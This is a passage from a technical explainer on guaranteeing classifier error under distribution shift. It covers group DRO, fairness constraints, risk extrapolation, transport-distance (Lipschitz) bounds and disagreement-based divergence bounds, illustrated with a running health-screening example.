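Suppose A and B start with equal weights, their losses are 0.03 and 0.23, and the step size is 1. After one example from each group, the weights are 0.45 and 0.55. If the losses don't change, B has 88% of the weight after ten such rounds, so training concentrates on B. Once the losses are equal, the weights stop changing.

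With standard settings, group DRO made little difference on two of the three datasets Sagawa and colleagues tried. Large networks can fit every training example, so the training loss is close to zero in all groups, leaving no worst group to improve. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs labelled by hair colour, both ordinary training and group DRO reached about 95% average accuracy but only 41.1% on the worst group.

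Regularisation, such as a penalty on large parameters or early stopping, prevents such a perfect fit. With a strong penalty, group DRO's worst-group accuracy on CelebA rose to 86.7%, while ordinary training's fell to 37.8%. A model that can't fit every example has to make more mistakes, and ordinary training puts them in rare groups, where they have little effect on the average.

Small groups are also more prone to overfitting. In Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs on artificial backgrounds, only 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land. For this group, accuracy with the strong penalty was 15.4 points lower on test data than on training data, compared with 1.0 point lower for the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues corrected for this by adding C/√n_g to each group's training loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a constant they tuned. Worst-group accuracy rose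 from 84.6% to 90.5%, but average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

The table shows average accuracy followed by worst-group accuracy after tuning. Upweighting, a simpler alternative, samples every group equally often. The task in MultiNLI is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Upweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
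| Waterbirds | 97.0% / 63.7% | 95.1% / 88.0% | 93.5% / 91.4% |
| CelebA | 94.9% / 47.8% | 92.9% / 83.3% | 92.9% / 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 82.8% / 66.4% | 81.2% / 64.8% | 81.4% / 77.7% |

Upweighting does nearly as well as group DRO on the image datasets, but it fails on MultiNLI because some groups are harder to fit than others even when they appear equally often.

On Waterbirds, ordinary training gives an average error of 3.0% and a worst-group error of 36.3%, while group DRO gives 6.5% and 8.6%. Someone who needs to keep error within 10% but doesn't know the target mixture could accept only the group DRO classifier, though the ordinary one would do better if the target mixture matched the source.

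### When equal group errors help

Developers can go further and require the classifier to have the same error on every group, a common constraint in work on fairness. Maity and colleagues derive when this lowers the overall target error. Suppose the best classifier under the constraint has 8% error on both A and B, while the unconstrained classifier still has 3% and 23%. The two have equal overall error when A makes up a share

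(23 − 8) / (23 − 3) = 75%

of the target. Equalising the errors helps if A's share is smaller and harms if it is larger. At the source mixture, it raises the error from 5% to 8%.

The health service might still prefer the constrained classifier, because its 8% error is within the limit for every mixture of A and B. But if the lowest error achievable equally in both groups were 12%, the constrained classifier would exceed the limit for every mixture, while the unconstrained one would still meet it with up to 35% of patients in B.

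Maity and colleagues also show that a fairness constraint can harm the target even when the best classifier for the target satisfies it. This requires a more detailed constraint, such as equal errors on sick patients in both groups and, separately, on healthy patients in both groups. Suppose A and B are equally large, 10% of patients in each are sick at the source and 60% at the target, and the developers can choose from three rules:

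| Rule | Error on sick patients, A / B | Error on healthy patients, A / B | Source error | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 20% / 20% | 1% / 1% | 2.9% | 12.4% |
| Sensitive | 5% / 5% | 10% / 10% | 9.5% | 7.0% |
| Uneven | 10% / 20% | 1% / 1% | 2.4% | 9.4% |

The sensitive rule is the best one for the target, and it satisfies the constraint. But developers who minimise source error choose the uneven rule without the constraint and the strict rule with it. The constraint therefore raises the target error from 9.4% to 12.4%, which is above the limit. The constraint removes a difference between A and B, but the shift that matters here is in how common the disease is.

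### Later results

Later comparisons of robust training methods found less consistent gains than Sagawa and colleagues did. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021) tested several methods on patient subpopulations, and none consistently improved on ordinary training, overall or in the worst case. Balanced sampling, or selecting the model with the best worst-case performance, typically did better than distributionally robust training. But some of the subpopulations were small and had few events, so the comparison may have missed real differences.

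Two years later, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) published a larger benchmark, *Change is Hard*, for which they trained over 10,000 models with 20 algorithms on 12 datasets, including chest X-rays and clinical notes. The algorithms improved worst-group accuracy under some kinds of shift but not others. Higher worst-group accuracy could also come with lower worst-case precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct). For a screening classifier, that would mean a larger share of the people it refers are healthy. Choosing the model with the best accuracy on its worst class worked surprisingly well, which is useful when group labels are missing because this method needs only ordinary class labels.

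In *Robust Satisficing Ensemble* (2026), the advantage of robust training depends on the size of the shift, measured on a scale from 0 (no shift) to 1. At 0, ordinary training had 78.5% accuracy and a distributionally robust method had 77.5%. The robust method was already slightly ahead at 0.32, and at 1 it led by 69.9% to 67.1%. The paper's proposed ensemble method had 77.6% accuracy at 0 and 72.0% at 1.

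A similar trade-off appears in models that predict survival times. *Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (2026) simulates two groups whose shares change from 95/5 to 80/20. Two robust methods could improve the worst group's c-statistic, but the overall c-statistic fell.

Pretraining on large amounts of data doesn't remove the problem. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) studies TabPFN, a model pretrained on synthetic tables that classifies a new row by comparing it with labelled rows. In the paper's simulation, two large groups each made up 45% of the labelled rows and two small groups 5% each, but all four were equally common in the test data. Accuracy averaged about 66% over the groups but was about 31% on the worst group.

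The model's attention weights, which determine how much each labelled row counts, may explain this. Labelled rows from the same group received 97% of the weight for the median test row from a large group, but only 23% for the median test row from a small group. Predictions for small groups therefore relied mainly on rows from other groups. Kim and colleagues estimated the groups by clustering and used group DRO to retrain 0.016% of the model's parameters, which raised the small-group share from 23% to 56%. On five real datasets, their method had a higher average worst-group accuracy than the other methods they compared that did not use true group labels.

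Estimated groups help with training, but a guarantee for them need not hold for the true groups. *ProME*, which uses true group labels only on validation data, divides the training data into two estimated groups. It reports an average worst-group accuracy of 87.0%, against 83.9% for the best earlier method with the same access to group labels. It also bounds the worst error over the estimated groups using the mean and variance of the group errors. For two groups, the worst error is the mean plus the standard deviation, so errors of 3% and 23% give 13% + 10% = 23%. The bound carries over to the true groups only if each of them is close in total variation to an estimated group. For right-or-wrong loss, a total variation of 0.05 could add as much as 5 percentage points to the error, which is the whole margin in the running example.

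Developers who can collect more data often don't need equal numbers from every group. In *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculated the accuracy of classifiers trained on 117,649 different mixtures of four groups, assuming Gaussian features. Balanced training data gave 92.1% accuracy on a balanced target. About a tenth of the mixtures gave at least 91.8%, including some that were substantially imbalanced.

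### Beyond mixtures of the observed groups

All these guarantees cover only mixtures of groups that the source contains. They don't apply to changes within a labelled group that contains several smaller, unlabelled ones, or to groups absent from the training data, which Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry (2020) deliberately included in their tests in *BREEDS*.

Risk extrapolation tries to go further by assuming that differences between unseen groups resemble the observed differences but may be larger. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) defines it as minimising the largest value of

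Σ λ_k R_k,

where the weights λ_k sum to 1 and none is below a chosen minimum. A minimum of zero gives ordinary mixtures and therefore group DRO. If the minimum is −0.5, the largest value for A and B is 1.5 × 23% − 0.5 × 3% = 33%, which is 10 points above B's error, or half the observed gap. Negative weights need not correspond to any real population, since they can imply negative probabilities. But the method gives developers a reason to make group errors equal, because equal errors stay the same however far one extrapolates. A simpler version minimises the sum of the group errors plus a multiple of their variance.

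For example, the task in Colored MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, is to distinguish the digits 0–4 from 5–9. A rule based on colour is wrong on 20% of images in one training group and 10% in the other, but on 90% of test images, where the link between colour and label is reversed. The best rule based on shape is wrong on 25% of images in every group. Group DRO selects the colour rule because its worst training error, 20%, is below the shape rule's 25%. Risk extrapolation selects the shape rule if the minimum weight is below −0.5, because the colour rule's extrapolated error is then above 25%. The minimum would have to be −7 to include the test group.

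In the experiment, the two versions of risk extrapolation reached test accuracies of 66.1% and 68.7%, compared with 22.3% for group DRO and 17.1% for ordinary training. However, some of these results came from settings tuned on the test set, which a health service without target labels couldn't do. The paper also reports results on the DomainBed benchmark, with models selected using only data from the training groups. The variance version had accuracy within one percentage point of ordinary training on all four datasets, including a version of Colored MNIST, where the accuracies were 52.1% and 52.0%.

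Risk extrapolation also performs poorly when some groups have noisier labels than others, because it treats a group that is inherently hard to classify the same way as one that the model has fitted badly. If 23% were the lowest achievable error on group B, equalising the errors would require raising group A's error to at least 23%.

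## Limiting the gap with a Lipschitz condition on the loss

The mixture bounds don't apply to new target patients, but if those patients resemble source patients, a Lipschitz condition can still limit the loss gap. As in the blood pressure example, the argument pairs source patients with similar target patients.

### From distance to loss gap

Let ℓ(x) be the classifier's expected loss on patients with record x, and suppose ℓ is the same function in both groups, as it is under covariate shift. If ℓ is Lipschitz with constant L, then ℓ(x) and ℓ(x′) differ by at most L × d(x, x′), where d(x, x′) is the distance between the two records.

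A transport plan pairs source patients with target patients and may split one patient's weight among several partners. The proof starts from any such plan.

1. Averaging ℓ(x) over the source members of the pairs gives the source error, and averaging ℓ(x′) over the target members gives the target error. The loss gap is therefore the average of ℓ(x′) − ℓ(x) over the pairs.
2. Each of these differences is at most L × d(x, x′), so the gap is at most L times the average distance within pairs.
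3. This is true for every plan, including the one with the smallest average distance. That smallest average is the transport distance W.

The result is

target error ≤ source error + L × W.

With L = 2 and W = 0.02, the gap is at most 4 percentage points, so the screening classifier's target error is at most 9%.

Suppose the only input is a reading of either 0.2 or 0.3, and that 80% of source patients but only 60% of target patients have the lower one. The plan with the smallest average distance moves 20% of patients from 0.2 to 0.3 and leaves the rest in place, so W = 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. If the expected loss is 1% at the lower reading and 21% at the higher one, L is 0.20/0.1 = 2. The source error is then 5% and the target error is 9%, so the gap of 4 points exactly equals the bound LW. A plan that moves 30% of patients up and 10% down has an average distance of 0.04, which gives a valid but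 weaker bound of 8 points.

Shen, Qu and colleagues (2017), in *Wasserstein Distance Guided Representation Learning for Domain Adaptation*, start from another formula for W, the Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality. It states that W is the largest difference between the two groups' averages for any function with Lipschitz constant 1. In the example, the reading itself has Lipschitz constant 1, and its average is 0.22 in the source and 0.24 in the target. W is therefore at least 0.02, which confirms that no plan has a smaller average distance. The duality also means that some function with constant L has a gap of exactly L × W, so a smaller bound requires further knowledge of the loss.

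### Jumps in the decision and in the label

Developers can train a classifier whose score changes gradually with the input, but this does not make the loss change gradually. The transport argument needs a limit on how much the loss changes when the input changes. The term "Lipschitz loss" can obscure this requirement because it can also refer to a different condition. In some theorems in the survey by Redko and colleagues, it refers to a limit on how much the loss changes when the prediction changes and the label stays the same. The hinge loss, a standard training loss, satisfies that condition.

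One obstacle is that a small change in the score can flip the classifier's decision. Suppose the score changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, and the classifier refers patients with a positive score. If every patient is sick, and the score is 0.001 for all source patients and −0.001 for all target patients, the groups can be as little as 0.002 apart. The error is still 0% on the source group and 100% on the target group.

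A loss computed from the score instead of the decision still depends on the true label, which can change abruptly between similar patients. Suppose the score is an estimated probability of disease and the loss is its absolute difference from the label, which is 0 for healthy and 1 for sick. A score of 0.3 has a loss of 0.3 for a healthy patient and 0.7 for a sick one. If everyone with a reading above 0.5 is sick and everyone below is healthy, the loss can jump at a reading of 0.5 even if the score barely changes there.

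When disease is partly random, its probability may change gradually with the patient's record. If both the score and the probability of disease have Lipschitz constant K, the expected absolute loss has a constant of at most 2K. *Domain Adaptation via Rebalanced Sub-domain Alignment* (2023) and a bound in *Discrepancy-Based Active Learning for Domain Adaptation* (2021) both assume that the labelling functions are Lipschitz as well as the classifiers. Developers control only the classifier, and whether the risk of disease varies smoothly with the record is a medical question. The same question arises for the work of Duchi and colleagues on worst-case subpopulations, which assumes that the expected loss is smooth.

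### A margin around the decision boundary

The usual fix is to replace the right-or-wrong loss with a ramp loss. The label is +1 for sick and −1 for healthy, and a patient's margin is the label times the score, so correct decisions have positive margins. For a chosen width γ, the ramp loss is 1 when the margin is zero or negative, falls linearly to 0 as the margin rises to γ, and stays at 0 for larger margins. It is never below the right-or-wrong loss. If the score has Lipschitz constant K and the label stays fixed, the ramp loss changes by at most K/γ per unit of distance.

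To keep the label fixed, the transport plan has to pair sick patients with sick patients and healthy patients with healthy patients. This is possible only if the disease is equally common in both groups. W is then the average of the two within-class distances, weighted by the class frequencies, and

target error ≤ share of source cases wrong or inside the margin + (K/γ) × W.

With K = 1, γ = 0.1, W = 0.02 and 8% of source cases wrong or inside the margin, the bound is 8% + 10 × 0.02 = 28%. That is far above the 10% limit, although the groups are as close together as in the first example.

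A wider margin gives a gentler slope but contains more source cases. Suppose that 5% of source patients are misclassified and the rest include 3% with margins between 0 and 0.1, another 3% between 0.1 and 0.2, and so on, evenly spread. The average source ramp loss is then 0.05 + 0.15γ, and the bound is

0.05 + 0.15γ + 0.02/γ.

The lowest value is about 16%, at γ ≈ 0.37. If the score is the only input, no method can guarantee a lower error from the same information. The correctly classified patients closest to the boundary, 11% of the total, have an average margin of about 0.18. Moving all of them just across the boundary uses up the full transport distance, 0.11 × 0.18 ≈ 0.02, and raises the error to 16%. To guarantee an error of at most 10%, the service would need W to be at most about 0.004.

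If the disease is more common in one group, the bound needs another term. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (Yeom, Chae and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the absolute change in each class's frequency by the source loss on that class, and adds the sum to the bound. Suppose the average ramp loss is 35% on sick patients and 5% on healthy ones, and the share of sick patients rises from 10% to 15%. The extra term is 0.05 × 35% + 0.05 × 5% = 2 points. The change in frequencies actually raises the loss by only 1.5 points, because the smaller share of healthy patients lowers it by 0.25 points, which the bound counts as an increase.

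Yeom and colleagues also extend the mixture bounds of the previous section to targets that are close to, but not exactly, a mixture. The target error is at most the error on the mixture plus L times the transport distance from the mixture to the target. For example, a mixture with 80% of patients from group A (3% error) and 20% from group B (23% error) has 7% error. If the target is within a transport distance of 0.01 of this mixture and L = 2, the target error is at most 9%.

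A practical drawback of the margin repair is that the service must know which target patients are sick to measure their distance from sick source patients. Without those labels, the service has to assume a limit on the within-class distances.

### Comparing the classifier with another classifier

Redko, Habrard and Sebban (2016), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation with Optimal Transport*, compare the classifier h with h*, the member of the class whose source and target errors add up to the joint error λ. They use h* because the difference between two smooth scores has no jumps, unlike the labels. The argument is simplest for absolute loss and scores with Lipschitz constant K, because |h − h*| then has a Lipschitz constant of at most 2K.

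1. The target error of h is at most its average difference from h* on the target plus the target error of h*.
2. By the transport argument, the average difference on the target is at most the average difference on the source plus 2K × W.
3. The average difference on the source is at most the source error of h plus the source error of h*.

Adding these up gives

target error ≤ source error + 2K × W + λ.

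If K = 1, W = 0.02 and λ = 2%, a source error of 5% means the target error can be as high as 11%. These errors are average absolute losses, not misclassification rates. If the service refers patients whose score is at least 0.5, each wrong decision has an absolute loss of at least 0.5, so the service could make the wrong decision for up to 22% of target patients.

Redko, Habrard and Sebban work in a space of functions built from a kernel, a measure of similarity between inputs. They also use the kernel to define distance, and they limit the size of the loss function in that space, which gives it a Lipschitz constant of 1. This assumption is strong because their paper introduces classifiers as functions with values 0 and 1, and with a continuous kernel no function in the space can jump between those values. Shen and colleagues avoid the kernel assumption by proving their bound from the dual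 formula, for a problem they set up as covariate shift.

Any change in the label rule enters these bounds through λ, because no classifier can do well on both groups if their labels conflict. But λ can be large even under covariate shift. Suppose readings are almost evenly spread between 0 and 1 in both groups, the groups are 0.02 apart, and disease begins at a reading of 0.5. The best score with constant K rises from 0 to 1 around 0.5 and has an absolute error of about 1/(4K) on each group, so λ is about 1/(2K). The bound then adds 0.04K + 0.5/K to the source error, which is at least 28 percentage points for every K, because lowering K worsens the fit to the jump in the labels and raising it increases the transport term.

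In *To transfer or not transfer*, Zhan and Zeng (2023) replace the joint error with a transport distance between source and target labels, which can be estimated from a few labelled target cases.

### Allowing some violations

A sharp change in the labels matters less if few patients are near it. Ruth Urner and Shai Ben-David turned this idea into a condition called probabilistic Lipschitzness. *A Novel Data-Dependent Learning Paradigm for Large Hypothesis Classes* (2025) gives a version for label probabilities. For a given L, this version measures the share of patients whose label probability differs from that of some other patient by more than L times the distance between them.

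If the record determines the label, a patient violates the condition when patients with the opposite label are less than 1/L away. Suppose readings are evenly spread between 0 and 1 and disease begins at 0.5. With L = 20, the 10% of patients between 0.45 and 0.55 violate the condition. With L = 100, 2% do.

For the transport argument, only violations within matched pairs matter. Suppose the loss satisfies the Lipschitz condition for all but a share φ of the pairs in the best plan. The loss can rise by at most 1 in each of the other pairs, so

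loss gap ≤ L × W + φ.

With L = 2, W = 0.02 and φ = 1%, the gap is at most 5 points, which is just low enough for the health service to accept the classifier. A larger L would leave fewer violations but increase the transport term.

Courty, Habrard and colleagues (2017), in *Joint distribution optimal transportation for domain adaptation*, apply the same idea to labels. Their condition, probabilistic transfer Lipschitzness, requires that in at most a share φ(L) of the matched source–target pairs, the labels differ by more than L times the distance between the two points. *Multi-source Domain Adaptation via Weighted Joint Distributions Optimal Transport* (2020) uses the condition with several source groups.

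Their bound uses a matching between labelled source patients and target patients labelled with the classifier's own predictions, rather than the classifier's source error. For absolute loss, the mismatch of a pair is L times the distance between the two patients, plus the difference between the source label and the target prediction. Apart from sampling error, the target error is at most the lowest average mismatch over all matchings, plus the joint error of the best classifier that satisfies the condition, plus φ(L). Suppose L = 2 and, in the best matching, paired patients are 0.02 apart on average and the prediction disagrees with the source label in 5% of pairs. The average mismatch is then 2 × 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.09, or 9%. If the joint error is 2% and φ(L) is 1%, the bound is 9% + 2% + 1% = 12%.

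Courty and colleagues train a classifier to make the average cost small by alternating between finding the best plan for the current predictions and refitting the classifier to the matched source labels. Their weight on distance is in effect a guess at the Lipschitz constant. The default weight, 1 divided by the largest distance between a source and a target case, worked very well in two of their three experiments. But a low cost alone is not evidence of a low target error. If the sick target patients most resemble healthy source patients, a classifier that labels them healthy has a low cost, and the mistakes appear only in the joint error and φ, which depend on target labels.

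### Disparities between groups of people

The transport argument also works for two groups within one population, with the probability of a decision in place of the loss. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, use it to relate the fair treatment of individuals to the fair treatment of groups. They start from a measure d, between 0 and 1, of how different two people are for the task. A classifier, which may make random decisions, treats individuals fairly if, for any two people, the probability of any outcome differs by at most d.

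If the transport distance between two groups is 0.02, the referral rates of such a classifier differ by at most 2 percentage points. If the distance is 0.3, then by the duality some classifier that satisfies the condition has referral rates 30 points apart. Treating similar people similarly therefore guarantees nearly equal rates only if the groups are close. But equal rates do not imply equal errors, since one group may contain more sick patients.

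When the groups are far apart, developers may have to choose between group fairness and individual fairness. *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness* (2024) studies the most accurate way, measured by squared loss, to give two groups the same distribution of predictions. It proves that this method violates the Lipschitz condition for every constant under certain assumptions, including that the original predictions differ between the groups.

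Dwork and colleagues consider justifying the distance one of the most challenging parts of their framework. They expect that a regulator or civil rights organisation would often supply the distance, and they want it to be public. A health service that relies on a Lipschitz bound has the same problem, because it must defend the claim that patients who are close under its distance have similar losses.

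#### When a disparity carries over

A classifier may treat two groups similarly at the source but not at the target. Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, bound the disparity between groups at the target:

target disparity ≤ source disparity + L · B.

Here B contains a limit on how far each group's distribution shifts, and L contains the most that disparity can increase per unit of shift in each group. In the rest of this section, L refers instead to a change in loss per unit of input distance.

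In the label-shift version, suppose the disparity is the difference between two groups' referral rates, and the classifier refers 80% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones in both groups. If the share of sick patients changes by at most 5 points in each group, each referral rate changes by at most 0.05 × (80 − 10) = 3.5 points, so the disparity rises by at most 7 points. The disparity doesn't rise if both groups change by the same amount in the same direction, but the bound doesn't account for direction. The bound grows with the difference between the referral rates for sick and healthy patients, so it is larger for a more accurate classifier and zero for one that refers both at the same rate.

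For covariate shift, Chen and colleagues use the ratio of each input's frequency at the target to its frequency at the source. Each group adds the square root of r(1 − r)V to the bound, where r is the group's referral rate at the source and V is the variance of that ratio among the group's source patients. With V = 0.04, a group adds 8 percentage points when r = 20% and 10 when r = 50%, which is the largest amount for any r at that V.

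Chen and colleagues tested both versions on about 1.6 million records from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey. The classifiers used ten features to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, and the groups were women and men. They applied classifiers trained on one state's data to another state in the same year, and classifiers trained on a state's 2014 data to the same state in 2018. A statistical test suggested that states differed mostly in their features and that changes over time were mostly in the labels, so they used the covariate-shift bound for comparisons between states and the label-shift bound for comparisons over time.

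For shifts over time, the bound on the difference in positive prediction rates was above the actual change and of the same order of magnitude. For shifts between states, it was useful only for some classification thresholds. These results are encouraging because neither assumption held exactly. But calculating the label-shift bound requires knowing how much the share of high earners changed in each group. The 2018 data supplied this, whereas someone deploying the classifier in 2014 would have had to predict it. Chen and colleagues also note that when both kinds of shift occur together, one cannot combine the two bounds without more information about the distributions in between.

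#### Auditing all nearby distributions

Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *From Fragile to Certified*, audit a classifier by calculating its largest disparity over all distributions within a chosen transport distance δ of the data. They did this because ordinary audits can be unstable. When they repeatedly drew samples of 1,000 cases from standard datasets, the measured disparity often varied widely, even for the same classifier.

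Common disparity measures depend on yes-or-no decisions, so they jump at the decision boundary, and standard Lipschitz bounds do not apply. The audit handles the jump directly, using a duality theorem that penalizes distance. Each case moves to the point where the increase in the audited quantity, minus the penalty for moving there, is largest. If the audited quantity is right-or-wrong loss and the score is the only input, the result is exactly the ramp loss, with a penalty of 1/γ per unit of distance. This is why the best margin gave the true worst case of 16% in the earlier example.

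The audit requires that cases do not cluster at the decision boundary, where a tiny shift could change many decisions. It also rules out changes to a person's group or label, so every distribution it covers has the same share of sick patients in each group as the data. It therefore does not cover the label shift that Chen and colleagues found over time. The auditor also has to choose δ, and the certificate does not cover the true target if it is further away than that.

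### Choosing a distance

The proof works for any distance, but L and W depend on which one is chosen. *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2022) considers a distance that is 1 between any two different inputs. W then equals total variation, and any loss between 0 and 1 has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. This distance ignores how similar two inputs are. If a miscalibrated monitor raises every reading by 0.02, the ordinary transport distance is 0.02, but total variation can be 1.

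The transport distance doesn't always give a stronger bound than total variation, although *Domain Adaptation via Rebalanced Sub-domain Alignment* describes it that way. If 1% of patients move a distance of 10 and L = 2, the transport bound is 20 points, while total variation limits the gap to 1 point. Because right-or-wrong loss can't rise by more than 1, one can replace L × d with the smaller of L × d and 1 for each pair. The proof still works, and the resulting bound is never worse than either of the others.

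With several inputs, the distance must also weight them against each other, for instance by setting how many years of age count as much as 10 mmHg of blood pressure. If the classifier's loss does not depend on some variable, such as an appointment number, including it makes W needlessly larger. But leaving out a variable that does affect the loss breaks the Lipschitz condition, because patients who differ only in that variable are at distance zero but have different losses.

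### Estimating L

One can calculate a safe value of L for a neural network's score from its weights, by multiplying the Lipschitz constants of its layers. For example, three layers with constants of 2 give a network with a constant of at most 8. The true constant may be much smaller, because one layer's steepest direction may not line up with the next layer's. Measuring the steepest slope between pairs of test patients can show that a claimed L is too low, but not that it is high enough, since a steeper pair may exist outside the test set.

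These methods apply to the score but not to the labels, whose smoothness must be estimated from data or medical knowledge. *Shoring Up the Foundations* (2022) estimates it by counting how often a case's near neighbours have a different label. The difference between two cases' label probabilities can't exceed the probability that their labels differ, so on average this estimate doesn't understate the difference. But it can be far too cautious when labels are noisy. If every patient has a 5% chance of disease, the label probability is constant, yet 9.5% of neighbouring pairs have different labels. An average over many neighbourhoods can also hide a few places where the probability changes sharply.

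### Estimating W

The service can estimate W from unlabelled records, but with many input variables it would need an enormous number of them. *Minimax Statistical Learning with Wasserstein Distances* (2017) uses a result in which the sampling error shrinks like n^(−1/d) for n patients and d variables. With 20 variables, halving the error takes 2²⁰ (about a million) times as many patients.

The error in estimating W from samples can be large. For example, if we draw two samples of 10,000 points from the uniform distribution on a 20-dimensional unit cube, the true distance between the distributions is zero. But a point in one sample is on average at least 0.72 from its nearest neighbour in the other, so the estimated W is at least about 0.72. With L = 2, the bound on the gap is then over 100 percentage points, which is too large to be useful. The bound does err on the safe side, because the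 estimate is on average no smaller than the true distance.

The theorem of Redko, Habrard and Sebban does not fully avoid this difficulty. Its sampling term shrinks like 1/√n and is about 4 points for 10,000 patients in each group and 95% confidence, but the theorem applies only above a minimum sample size that grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 20 variables, the minimum is more than 4 × 10²⁸ times an unspecified constant.

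Shen and colleagues measure distance between learned features instead of raw inputs. A network called the feature extractor turns each record into a shorter list of numbers. To find the function in the dual formula, they train a second network, the critic, to make its average output differ as much as possible between the two groups, with a penalty that keeps its slope close to 1. They then train the feature extractor to reduce this difference, while training a classifier to predict the source labels from the features.

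This works as a training method, but the critic's output is not a safe value for W. The output may be too low if training doesn't find the best function. It may also be too high, because the penalty discourages slopes other than 1 but doesn't rule them out.

Yeom and colleagues avoid calculating W by replacing it with the sum of three terms: a training loss that pulls cases of the same class together, the spread of the source features, and the diameter of the feature space. The sum can guide training, but it never bounds W more tightly than the diameter alone, because no transport distance can exceed the diameter and the other two terms are never negative.

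With learned features, a change of scale can also be mistaken for progress. If the feature extractor divides all its outputs by 10, W falls from 0.02 to 0.002. For the classifier to give the same answers as before, its score must change ten times as fast per unit of distance, so L rises from 2 to 20 and the bound is still 4 points. A smaller W after training improves the guarantee only if L has not risen in proportion, so developers who report only one of these numbers have not shown that the gap is smaller.

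## Limiting the gap by how much classifiers disagree

The transport bound needs a distance between patients and a limit on how fast the loss changes with that distance. Another method that uses unlabelled target records needs neither, and compares the groups only through differences that classifiers in the hypothesis class can detect. Two classifiers disagree on a patient when they give that patient different labels, so anyone with the records can count disagreements without knowing who is sick.

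### The bound for a whole class

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved that for right-or-wrong loss every classifier in the class satisfies

target error ≤ source error + ½d + λ.

Here d is the HΔH-divergence, where H is the hypothesis class and Δ stands for the difference between two of its members. Any two classifiers in the class disagree on some share of source patients and some share of target patients. The largest difference between these two shares, over all pairs of classifiers, is ½d. If one pair disagrees on 10% of source patients and 13% of target patients, and no other pair's shares differ by more, ½d is 3 percentage points.

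As in the transport bound of Redko, Habrard and Sebban, λ is the joint error, the smallest sum of source and target errors that a single classifier in the class can reach, and h* is the classifier that reaches it. The proof follows the same steps, with disagreements in place of differences between scores. Only the step from source to target changes, and it now uses the fact that the rate at which h and h* disagree is at most ½d higher on target patients than on source patients. Applying the triangle inequality once in each group gives the source error and λ terms as before.

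With a source error of 5%, ½d of 3 points and λ of 1 point, the screening classifier's target error is at most 9%, which the health service can accept. If λ is 30 points instead, the bound is 38%. The unlabelled records could be the same in both cases, so we cannot determine λ from them.

A small λ means that some rule in the class works well on both groups. Ben-David and colleagues expected this for product reviews, where a rule that counts approving and disapproving words should work for both books and kitchenware. A large λ can reflect a difference between the groups' labelling rules, a class that contains no accurate rule, or noisy labels. Suppose the two groups are identical and the best rule has 4% error on each. Then λ is 8%, and the bound for a classifier with 5% source error is 13%, even though its target error is also 5%. Wang and Mao (2024), in *On f-Divergence Principled Domain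 Adaptation*, mention the error of one group's labelling rule on the other group as an alternative to λ, but this also depends on target labels.

Unlike the additive discrepancy, the HΔH-divergence leaves changes in the labels to λ, which is why unlabelled records are enough to estimate it.

### Estimating the divergence

To estimate d, the service can mix source and target records, label each record with the group it came from, and train a second classifier, called a discriminator, to tell the groups apart. If the discriminator mistakes 48% of source records for target records and 49% of target records for source records, its error rates sum to 97%, and the estimate of ½d is 100 − 97 = 3 points. Random guessing gives an estimate of zero because its error rates sum to 100%, while a perfect discriminator gives 100 points.

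The bound holds only if the search covers every discriminator that marks the patients on whom some pair of classifiers disagrees, and finds the best one. With cut-off rules on a single measurement, each such discriminator marks an interval, and a computer can check them all. With linear rules on many measurements, finding the discriminator with the fewest mistakes is computationally intractable in general. Ben-David and colleagues therefore trained an ordinary linear discriminator, and they note that the result is only a lower bound on the divergence. The health service needs an upper bound, which this method can't provide because a poor discriminator may fail to separate groups that a better one could.

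Sampling error adds another term. Its size depends on the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Linear rules on 20 measurements have a VC dimension of 21. With 10,000 unlabelled records from each group and 95% confidence, the theorem adds 82 percentage points for these rules. Reducing this to 1 point would take about 130 million records per group, which is still far fewer than estimating the transport distance would take.

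Even when the bound is too loose to serve as a guarantee, it can help to rank source groups. Ben-David and colleagues trained classifiers to tell positive from negative Amazon reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchenware, then tested them on reviews of clothing. The more easily the discriminator could distinguish a product's reviews from clothing reviews, the higher the error on clothing. For books and DVDs, though, the estimated distance alone was well above one half, so the bound would have allowed a classifier worse than random guessing. They also left out λ because they considered it negligible for this task.

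### Why the worst pair is too pessimistic

The pair of classifiers that determines d may be unrelated to the classifier in use. In the earlier cut-off example, with source inputs spread evenly between 0 and 2 and target inputs between 0 and 1, a cut-off at 0.6 has 5% source error and 10% target error. But cut-offs at 0 and 1 disagree on half the source inputs and all the target inputs, so ½d is 50 percentage points and the bound on target error is 55%.

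It is enough to compare the classifier in use with every other member of the class. In the proof, one member of the pair is always h, so ½d can be replaced with the largest value of

(share of target patients on whom h and f disagree) − (share of source patients on whom h and f disagree)

over all f in the class. For the cut-off at 0.6, the worst f is a cut-off at 0, which disagrees with it on 30% of source inputs and 60% of target inputs. The bound falls from 55% to 35%.

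This version also drops the absolute value in the definition of d. If h and f disagree on 20% of source patients but only 5% of target patients, the HΔH-divergence counts a difference of 15 points, even though lower disagreement among target patients cannot raise the bound on target error. In Wang and Mao's experiments, keeping the absolute value overestimated the difference between groups.

### Training a critic

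Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, made the one-classifier version practical for neural networks. The disagreement discrepancy is the expression above, for a given h and f. If the same rule labels both groups correctly, its disagreements with h are exactly h's mistakes, so

target error = source error + disagreement discrepancy between h and the true rule.

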